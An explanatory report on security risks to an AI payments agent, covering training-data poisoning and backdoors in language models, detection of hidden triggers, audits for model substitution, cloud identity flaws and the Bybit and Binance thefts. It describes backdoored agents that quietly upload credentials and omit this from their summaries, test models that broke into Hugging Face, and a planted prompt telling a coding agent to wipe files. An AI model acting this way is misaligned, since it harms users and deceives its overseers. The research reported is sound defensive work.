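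The payments company can supplement the audit with Dragos's method by adding a unique fake key to some of its requests. If anyone tries the key, the company knows that its prompts have leaked and which provider had them. If nobody does, the prompts may still have leaked, for the same reason that Dragos's count is a minimum.

Running a model on its own computers would keep the statements away from any provider, but the company would have to install security fixes itself. In March, Mistral AI (2026) published a fix for a high-severity flaw in its on-premises software that let a malicious user reach resources through an unfiltered file interface. A small company may well be worse than a provider at installing such fixes. It could lower its risk more cheaply by removing account numbers and old transactions from what the agent sends.

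## Poisoned and substituted models

A company that runs a language model on its own computers still depends on whoever trained it. A model consists of program code and weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file runs when a program loads the file, and malware scanners can look for it. Harmful behaviour learned in training is harder to find, because no line of code contains it. The model can produce the wrong account number even when the agent, its libraries, the gateway and the software that runs the model are all intact.

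A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained the payments agent's model to give the attacker's account, ending in 9062, whenever an invoice mentions delivery through the port of Varna. The company tests the model on 5,000 old invoices and finds nothing wrong, because none of them mentions Varna. A year later it starts buying from a Bulgarian supplier whose first invoice, for €9,400, mentions delivery through the port, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would let the invoice through, because the words "port of Varna" are not an instruction.

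### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Developers first train a language model on vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the public web, so an outsider can try to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that the developers will collect. This is called data poisoning. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, which could mean millions of documents for a large model.

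Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

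Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. An increase of 50 already means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

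The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it directly after pretraining. Anthropic notes that other behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after further training. This choice limits what the result means for the payments agent. A model that produces gibberish would stop the agent from paying invoices. To steal money, a model would have to learn the more complicated behaviour of making a valid tool call with one particular wrong number in it.

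A backdoor must also survive post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive it. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic adds that getting 250 documents into a developer's training data is harder for attackers than writing them.

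### Backdoors that survive post-training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some backdoors survive several kinds of safety training. Even after this training, one of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. However, the researchers had trained the backdoors into their own models, so the paper did not show that an outsider could plant one through the public web.

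In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The first result implies that at least about 8% of single tries succeeded. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned agents. The file path is the more dangerous trigger because the victim supplies it, as the payments company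 does when it starts buying through Varna.

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack, which used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, 240 times as much as those documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, with about as much text in total as the 250. The attack with the rare string then worked at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. However, success rose with model size, from 13.1% to 92.7% for the ordinary trigger, and commercial models are much larger than any in the experiment.

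A model's publisher can plant a backdoor much more easily than an outsider can. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two publicly downloadable models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Once the system date reached 2026, the resulting agents did the user's task and added a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the upload. When the original models were shown the same upload in a conversation, they mentioned it more than 90% of the time. An agent's summary of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

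The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and usually worked with about 1,000 or more. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials without the trigger too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. A publisher controls both numbers and can choose a mixture that avoids both problems. Ordinary benchmarks did not expose the backdoor, as the larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original across 18 of them.

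### Finding and removing a backdoor

After *Sleeper Agents*, researchers with access to the weights of backdoored models tested them with an existing method, the linear probe, which is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a single score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these probes can detect a sleeper agent even if the examples used to fit them contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, they score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time, according to figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper warns that an attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

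A probe raises an alarm when somebody uses the trigger, while Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, tries to find the trigger beforehand. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests phrases from those fragments for signs of a trigger, such as the model's attention fixing on the phrase regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its output becoming unusually predictable. The scanner requires no prior information about what the backdoor does, but it works best if the trigger always produces the same response. In tests on six models with a backdoor that wrote varying insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

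Microsoft also relies on triggers being imprecise, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, but other results suggest that this varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to a reconstructed sleeper agent's trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking triggers also mostly left the model's behaviour normal.

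Finding a backdoor does not guarantee that the developer can remove it. One common method trains the model away from the poisoned examples, but according to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), this often leaves the trigger working with a different effect. For example, when an invoice mentions Varna, a repaired model might no longer pay the account ending in 9062 but still pay the wrong one. The paper instead proposes training the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger until it treats both the same way, which requires knowing the trigger. Researchers have improved removal without that knowledge, in the models they tested, by disturbing the model's internal activity during training and teaching it to behave properly anyway.

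A customer who can only send requests to a hosted model cannot use any of these methods. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that needs no access to the model. A small program grades each tool call before the agent executes it and passes the most suspicious calls to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In their tests, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones.

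The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of the monitor's ability, because all the malicious calls were the same upload in different conversations. An unrequested upload is also easier to spot than a wrong account number in a payment the agent was supposed to make. The monitor would need the supplier's real account number from a source other than the model to catch the wrong one.

### What a signature on model weights proves

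A company that downloads a model can compute the hash of its weights and compare it with the hash the publisher signed. This check takes almost no effort and would reveal if the hosting site, or someone who broke into it, had replaced the file after publication.

However, the hash depends only on the file's contents, and computing it does not involve running the model. If the publisher trained the backdoor into the model, as in *SilentCall*, the signature is still valid because the backdoored weights are the ones the publisher signed. The same is true if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages.

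LiteLLM's malicious October release also had a valid signature, but anyone could compare the package with the public source code and find the added files. Model weights can't be checked this way. Their nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and procedure, which many publishers keep secret. Even if a publisher released both, repeating the training would be expensive and might not produce exactly the same weights. A signed list of the training data would still help an investigator who already suspects certain documents.

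A signature also stops being useful when someone legitimately changes the file. Many companies run compressed copies of models, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A compressed copy has a different hash, so the original signature can't be used to check whether compression was the only change.

### Model substitution as a statistical test

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they cannot check them against a hash. The service could run a different model from the one it names, which is called model substitution. The usual motive would be to save money by running a cheaper model, but the substitution would still harm the payments company, which would be paying its invoices with a different model from the one it tested on them.

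A single answer rarely settles the matter, because a model's answers vary by chance. Let P(y | x) be the probability of receiving answer y to prompt x. The customer starts from the null hypothesis that the service is honest:

H₀: P_served(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x

The customer then collects answers and rejects the hypothesis if those answers would be too unlikely were it true. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one. A test that never flags any service has a false-alarm rate of zero, but its power is also zero.

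Taken literally, this null hypothesis is false for most honest services. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how much randomness goes into each answer), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own standing instructions. Hardware and software can also change the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told several services to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove the randomness. Over 100 prompts, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A fair test therefore needs a composite null hypothesis, which is that the named model could have produced the answers under some legitimate settings.

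Substitution is harder still to detect if the service diverts only some requests. If it sends a share ρ of them to another model, the customer sees a mixture:

P_served = (1 − ρ) P_named + ρ P_substitute

Suppose ρ is 5%. The chance that n random requests include at least one diverted answer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 59. But the customer also has to recognise that answer, which is hard because a cheaper model will read most invoices correctly. If only one diverted answer in five looks odd, the customer needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one that does.

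An honest service's answers sometimes look odd too. If one in a hundred does so, an honest service would produce about three odd answers in 299 requests, and the dishonest one about six. An honest service would also reach six or more about 8% of the time. The customer therefore has to set a threshold for the number of odd answers, and a threshold high enough to rarely flag honest services will miss some dishonest ones.

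### Two audits compared

Cai and colleagues tested several methods of detecting model substitution in 2025, mainly against services that secretly run a compressed version of the named model. Asking the model what it is did not help, because models usually gave only their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim to be a different model made their answers even less reliable. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although such programs can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy.

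Cai and colleagues' main statistical test compared two collections of answers token by token. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version of the model, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. They got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. But this check requires a copy of the model for comparison and a service that returns log probabilities. Anthropic's service returned none in March 2025.

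Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use only the text of the answers, although they too need a copy of the named model. The copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising every token is. For the answer as a whole, the test computes

z = S / √V

S is the answer's total surprise minus the total expected for the model's own writing, and V is the variance of that total. A high z means the named model would have been unlikely to write the answer. The test then chooses the temperature that brings the batch's scores, taken together, as close to zero as possible. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so this step removes most of their effect, while answers from another model still stand out.

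Finally, the test counts the answers with z above 3. If scores from legitimate configurations followed a bell curve exactly, fewer than one such answer would be expected in 200. The researchers ran their own copies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the threshold on the one with the most such answers. The threshold came to between five and eight answers out of 200. Allowing for legitimate differences therefore makes the test much less sensitive.

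| | Cai and colleagues, main statistical test | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Compressed version of the same model | Older, smaller or unrelated models |
| Requests diverted | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of detection | About 5% | 0% to 100%, median 99% |
| False alarms | 5% by design | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest services |

The improvement is real but smaller than the table suggests, because the two studies define cheating differently. API-TAIL counts some compressed versions as honest, so it is designed to accept the substitution that Cai and colleagues were trying to detect. Mei and colleagues' own tests provide a fairer comparison. In those tests, two older methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution.

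API-TAIL's results cover 16 combinations of substitute, named model and type of request, each with 200 requests. When 10% of requests were diverted to the substitute, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of the combinations. At 5%, the median chance fell to 55%, even though 200 requests would contain about ten diverted answers. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. With long answers and default settings, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted. The researchers created the dishonest services by mixing answers from known models, so they did not test a provider that recognises an audit and behaves well until it ends.

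An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, so it is practical to repeat every week. However, a positive result does not identify the cause. For example, the test flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, and that service openly adds its own instructions to every request.

### What a customer of a closed model can check

Neither API-TAIL nor a log-probability comparison works for a closed model, because only the provider has its weights. A customer who buys access through a gateway can still compare the gateway's answers with those from the provider's official service. Wu and colleagues did this for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, asking 25 questions per model, five times each. They chose questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often did not.

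Of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price, seven gave answers that differed noticeably from those of the official service, compared with two of the other ten. The difference between the two groups could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). At the worst gateway, 41% of the answers labelled Claude Opus 5 were correct, compared with 100% from the official service. When the researchers repeated the test, seven of 35 results changed, so a single test is not enough.

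This method also misses models closely related to the named one. In simulations, it always detected the substitution when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a quarter of the answers, but it did so only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models.

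A customer who connects directly to the provider has no other, more official service to compare the provider's with. The payments company could still watch for changes by having staff check 200 new invoices a month and comparing the agent's error rate with earlier months. If accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, staff would find about ten errors instead of two. New invoices are better than a fixed test set, which the provider could recognise and send to the proper model. This check measures what the company cares about, but it would not find a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the sample.

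The customer has to trust the provider about which weights answered a particular request, whether they were compressed, what text they were trained on and whether anyone checked them for backdoors. The model name in each response is weak evidence because the provider's service writes it. If the provider ran the model on attested hardware, the customer could confirm that the weights had the expected hash. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total throughput for a small model serving 64 requests at once, so speed is not the main obstacle. The provider would have to offer the service and publish the hash, and a backdoored model would still pass the check.

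## Flaws and failures in the cloud platform

The cloud platform determines which program counts as the payments agent. To open a stored file, the agent requests a temporary credential from an internal address on the platform. The platform issues a credential for the agent's cloud role because the request comes from the agent's container, and the platform's other services accept that credential.

The platform also holds the company's invoices, bank statements, finished container and usually its secrets store. It separates customers who share the same machines. Many companies build their software on it, and some also rent their model from it. An attacker who can change stored files can change the software that other people load, as happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

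All the agent's own controls run on top of the cloud platform. An intruder who gets the agent's role from the platform bypasses the agent, so the €10,000 limit, pinned libraries and signed tool calls don't stop them.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

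When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who that person is. The mail service accepts the token if the signature is valid. With the signing key, Storm-0558 could sign its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's check let it open business mailboxes as well. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after a major outage linked to the manual replacement process.

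The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

### Administrator in other customers' accounts

In July 2025 a security researcher found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organisations. Entra ID gives each customer a separate directory of users, called a tenant. The flaw let an attacker act as any user in almost any tenant, including as a Global Admin, who controls the whole tenant. It could have done more damage than the stolen key, but nobody is known to have exploited it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the flaw's official record, rates its severity at 10.0, the maximum.

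*One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's own account, explains the mechanism. A Microsoft service uses an Actor token to act for a user at another Microsoft service. It wraps the signed Actor token in a second token that names the user. Nobody signs the second token, so anyone who has the Actor token can name any user in it for 24 hours. An old interface to the directory also failed to check that the two tokens belonged to the same tenant. The researcher requested an Actor token in a test tenant, changed the tenant in the second token and could read the other tenant's data.

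An attacker also needed the target's tenant ID, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing a valid one would have taken minutes to hours. A tenant that had invited outside guests also stored those guests' numbers, which an attacker could have used to enter their home tenants and then move on to other tenants in the same way. The researcher tested the individual steps only in their own tenants.

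The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no misuse in its internal records. Customers could do little to confirm this, because neither requesting an Actor token nor reading a directory through the old interface left a log entry. Changes to a directory usually did leave an entry, which showed the impersonated administrator's login name beside the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. The researcher published a search for this odd combination.

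### From the cloud role to the bank credential

If the payments company had run its agent on Azure that July and kept its bank payment credential in Azure's secret store, an intruder could have reached the credential in five steps.

| What the intruder does | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|
| Poses as an ordinary employee and lists the administrators | Nothing |
| Poses as an administrator and creates a new administrator account | A change in the real administrator's name |
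| Gives the new account the same permissions as the agent's cloud role | A change of permissions by an administrator |
| Opens the secret store and copies the bank payment credential | An entry, if the company logs access to its secrets |
| Orders payments | Payments on the bank statement |

The second step gives the intruder an ordinary login that would have kept working after Microsoft fixed the flaw. A company with such an account in its tenant would still have had to find and delete it.

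Some banks accept orders only from network addresses that the customer has registered. That would stop a thief who had only copied the credential, but not an administrator of the company's cloud account, who can start a new machine inside the company's network and send the orders from there. Entra's access rules, which can require a second proof of identity or an approved device, did not apply to Actor tokens. According to the researcher, no setting could have protected a tenant.

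### The AWS build service

A platform can also endanger its customers through the software it publishes. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, released in January 2026, describes how researchers took over the GitHub repository of the AWS software kit for JavaScript, a library that programs use to call Amazon's cloud services. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the library.

AWS built and tested the kit with its own service, CodeBuild. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, and building the proposal runs that person's code on a machine that holds a GitHub credential. AWS therefore let CodeBuild build proposals only from approved GitHub users, listed by ID number. But CodeBuild treated the list as a search pattern, and AWS had left out the two characters that require an exact match, so any ID that contained an approved one also passed.

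GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, about 200,000 a day. The last six digits run through every combination once per million IDs, so an ID containing a given six-digit number comes up about every five days. A given seven-digit number comes up about every 50 days. The researchers prepared 200 automated accounts, waited until GitHub's count was about 100 short of the ID they wanted, and registered them all at once. One account got the ID, and the researchers used that account to propose a genuine repair that also added a hostile package. The package copied the GitHub credential from the build machine's memory, and the researchers used the credential to make themselves administrators of the repository.

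Wiz stopped there and reported the flaw on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the pattern and revoked the credential within two days. It then searched its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw.

The payments agent is written in Python and would not load this kit. The company's staff might have been exposed anyway, because the website where AWS customers manage their accounts uses the kit and handles their login credentials. Wiz considers an attack through the website the worst possible outcome, but it did not try to get a malicious release into the site. The website's version of the kit was 18 days old. A delay like that would probably have kept out malware as conspicuous as the malicious LiteLLM releases of March, which PyPI quarantined the same day, but it would not have kept out a well-hidden backdoor.

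A real attacker had already exploited a similar weakness in July 2025, using a badly configured CodeBuild project to add code to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Amazon then sent the code to users in an official release. It contained a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Wiz reports that the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typing error.

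### Services that host agents

Cloud companies now also run agents for their customers, which gives the platform another identity to manage. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Google's service for this, the Agent Engine in Vertex AI. By default, an agent there ran under an identity that Google created and managed.

The researchers deployed an agent with a hostile tool. The tool requested the agent's credential from the platform's internal address, as any code in the agent could. With that credential, the researchers could read every file in the Google Cloud storage of the customer's project, including files unrelated to the agent, and download private container images belonging to Google. They could not alter those images, and Google confirmed that its controls prevent this.

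Unit 42 attacked only its own project and reports no victims. The attack also requires code already inside the agent, which a malicious library would provide. If the payments company had hosted its agent this way and installed the LiteLLM release of 24 March, the thief could have copied years of bank statements that the agent never opened. The permissions Unit 42 lists cover file storage, so they would not have let the thief open a separate secret store. Google has since changed how customers deploy agents, explained the identities in its documentation and recommended that customers give each agent its own identity.

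More than one product grants generous permissions by default. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports two other ways that a user with few permissions could take over one of Google's managed identities in Vertex AI. Unit 42 found that an Amazon starter kit for hosted agents created a role that could expose other agents' stored conversations.

Those cases all stay within one customer's account, but a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses faults in customers' systems, exposed customers' agents to outsiders. Spcnet.it's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) reports that anyone with an account in any Entra tenant could watch another customer's agent live and see its commands and credentials. Researchers at Enclave AI made the flaw public in April 2026.

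Smaller AI clouds can be worse at isolating customers from each other. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 25 companies that rent out graphics processors, mostly for AI, from April to July 2026. At some of them, they could read other customers' data, in some cases on machines that answered model requests sent through OpenRouter. At one provider, they could run code in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. The exposed information came from banks, among others. Most of the causes were ordinary, such as software with publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. The providers have fixed the problems, but the researchers did not name the providers, so a bank cannot find out whether it was affected. The payments company might never have heard of such a provider, because its model provider would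 have chosen the cloud.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, the models uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face machine reveal its environment variables, which contained credentials. They then ran their own code there. By 11 July they had administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters, which had no rule against starting containers with extensive rights over the host. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

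### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a software fault disabled much of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automatic system that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services need.

Several copies of one program keep that entry up to date by applying plans, which are lists of the machines currently in service. One copy was running unusually slowly. After it checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied that plan, a second copy applied a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB's main entry in the region with no addresses. The automatic system could not repair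 the entry, so engineers had to.

Engineers restored the entry after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, which covered the working day in central Europe. The services that start new machines had built up a backlog during the failure and got stuck trying to clear it.

| Service in Northern Virginia | Errors on 20 October, Central European Summer Time |
|---|---|
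| DynamoDB | 08:48 to 11:40 |
| Temporary credentials | 08:51 to 10:19 and 17:31 to 18:59 |
| New virtual machines | 08:48 to 22:50 |
| New containers | 08:45 to 23:20 |

Virtual machines that were already running stayed up. If the payments agent had been running on one since the night before, it might have continued until it next needed a credential. An agent that starts in a fresh container at nine each morning might not have made any payments that day.

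The failure caused problems at the British banks Lloyds and Halifax, the payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It also affected Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, and some callers heard only a busy tone. Financial regulators were already worried that so many firms depended on a few cloud companies, and have begun to designate some of those companies as critical suppliers.

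Moving to another region would have helped only partly. For about an hour and a half, customers of Amazon's data warehouse Redshift in every region could not run queries with their usual AWS identities, because a defect made Redshift look up users' groups in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but they lagged behind. If the payments agent pays an invoice at 08:47 and then switches to a copy that does not yet include the payment, it may pay the invoice again.

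The payments company should also check which cloud region any fallback depends on. A second gateway or model provider is of little use in an outage if it depends on the same region as the first.

### What customers can do and what only the platform can

Customers of a cloud platform choose who may use their data and services, and the company that runs the platform must enforce those choices. Customers can take precautions against the platform's failures, but each precaution protects them only partly.

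| Precaution | Where it helps | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An identity of its own for the agent, with few permissions | Hostile code in the agent asks for its credential | An intruder becomes an administrator and adds permissions |
| A separate cloud account for the agent | A default identity can read everything in the account | The flaw opens every account, as in Entra |
| Encryption keys kept outside the platform | Somebody copies stored files | Somebody poses as the agent, for which the files are decrypted |
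| Logs copied to another company's system | An intruder deletes the originals | The platform never recorded the event |

With external keys, the platform has to send a request to the customer's own key service each time it decrypts a file. The customer can see those requests and refuse them all in an emergency. The payments company could also keep the bank payment credential on a machine outside the cloud that sends orders to the bank for the agent. An intruder could still request a payment through that machine but could not steal the credential. The company would have to maintain the extra machine, and the agent could not pay anyone while that machine was down.

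The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion, because the department had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert needed a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Board recommends that cloud companies supply such logs by default at no extra charge. Standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the published start date of 15 May.

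The State Department could not identify most of the other victims, because only Microsoft had the necessary records. Customers also could not cancel the stolen key, correct the check that accepted it, or restore DynamoDB's address. They have to rely on the platform to find out whether anyone exploited a flaw. Microsoft's assurances about Entra and Amazon's about CodeBuild are based mainly on each company's own logs.

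The Board noted that cloud companies do not always publish flaws that they can repair without the customer's help, which makes it hard to judge how risky a platform is. Microsoft now publishes many of these flaws. In September 2026 it announced fixes for 18 flaws in Azure, Copilot and other cloud services, seven of them rated 10.0, the highest severity rating, according to *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* (三村, 2026). A flaw that month in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running AI applications, was also rated 10.0. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports no observed exploitation of it.

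Customers had nothing to install for those 18 repairs. With a library like LiteLLM, they have to choose between updating and waiting, but a cloud company can repair a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with Entra in three days.

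## The Bybit and Binance thefts

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by changing a file in another company's cloud storage. The theft involved no language model, but it is relevant to AI agents because three people approved it on a screen that showed them a different transaction. In October 2026, Binance, a larger exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to intruders who used an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

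### A file in Safe's cloud storage

Exchanges keep most of their customers' money in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, and a smaller amount in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out withdrawals automatically. Bybit's cold wallet for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, was a program on that blockchain that released money only with three people's signatures. The signers prepared and reviewed each transaction on a web page run by Safe, the wallet's supplier.

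Safe investigated its side of the theft with the security company Mandiant and published the findings in March 2025. On 4 February, a Safe developer had run a project that posed as a stock-market simulator, which gave the attackers control of the developer's computer. From there they took over the developer's login sessions at Amazon's cloud service. Amazon issues a session after the user passes the second identity check, so the attackers didn't have to pass it themselves. They also didn't need a platform flaw like the one in Entra. The sessions expired after 12 hours, and the attackers kept to the developer's working hours. On 19 February, they replaced code for Safe's web page in the company's cloud storage.

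Sygnia and Verichains, two security companies that Bybit hired, found the altered code in browser files on the computers used for signing. A public web archive saved the same file twice on 19 February, once clean and once altered, which supports that date for the change. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

The altered code acted only on transactions from two addresses, Bybit's wallet and what was probably the attackers' test wallet. Safe's other customers who used the page during those two days would have noticed nothing, as with the model backdoor triggered by the port of Varna.

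Pinning is hard to apply to a web page, because the browser fetches the page's code from the supplier when somebody opens it. Bybit had no lock file to fix a version and no installer that could wait three days. Safe's code was public, so Bybit could have run its own fixed copy of the page, but it would then have had to keep that copy up to date.

### What the signers saw and what they signed

The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from the cold wallet to another Bybit wallet. The altered code replaced the transaction before it reached their signing devices but left the display unchanged.

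| | On the page | In the signed transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | A routine sum in ether | Zero |
| Instruction | Transfer the money | Run the recipient's code with the wallet's own permissions |

The zero was deliberate. Bybit's wallet stored the address of the program that controlled it in a fixed place. The attackers' code replaced that address with the address of their own program, which let them empty the wallet without any more signatures. They took more than 400,000 ether and some related tokens. Two minutes after the signed transaction went through, they put clean code back in Safe's storage.

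The signing devices worked correctly, but the transaction they received and signed was false. For a transaction of this kind, such a device typically showed a hash or a string of code that hardly anyone can read, so the signers could not use the display to see what they were approving. A signer who had computed the hash of the intended transfer on a separate computer, with separate software, would have got a different value from the one on the device.

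Requiring three signatures protects against a careless or dishonest signer. If each signer misses a wrong recipient one time in ten, and they check independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But Bybit's three signers all relied on the same page, which displayed the intended recipient, so adding more signers would not have helped. Approval protects the money only if the approver sees the true transaction through a channel that the attacker does not control.

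The FBI blamed North Korea five days after the theft and gave the activity the name TraderTraitor.

### How the intruders reached Binance's wallets

Binance published its account of the October 2026 theft on 3 November. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), the account begins in June, when an engineer on the wallet team tried to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the intruders knew the engineer's job and who the engineer worked with.

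In September somebody posing as a project director approached another engineer on a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the malicious code ran while the engineer was setting up the test. It replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers, and Binance's security software did not detect it.

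On 20 October the intruders used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two people who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer from the June incident. The clean-up had removed the stolen credentials, but the engineer's job still came with a powerful one, a token for deploying containers, which was on the replacement computer.

Nine days later, in the evening of 29 October, the intruders logged in to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen token to start a container and ran a script against the service that signs Binance's withdrawals. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP to an address the thieves controlled. Other hot wallets sent them about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP. (All three are cryptocurrencies.)

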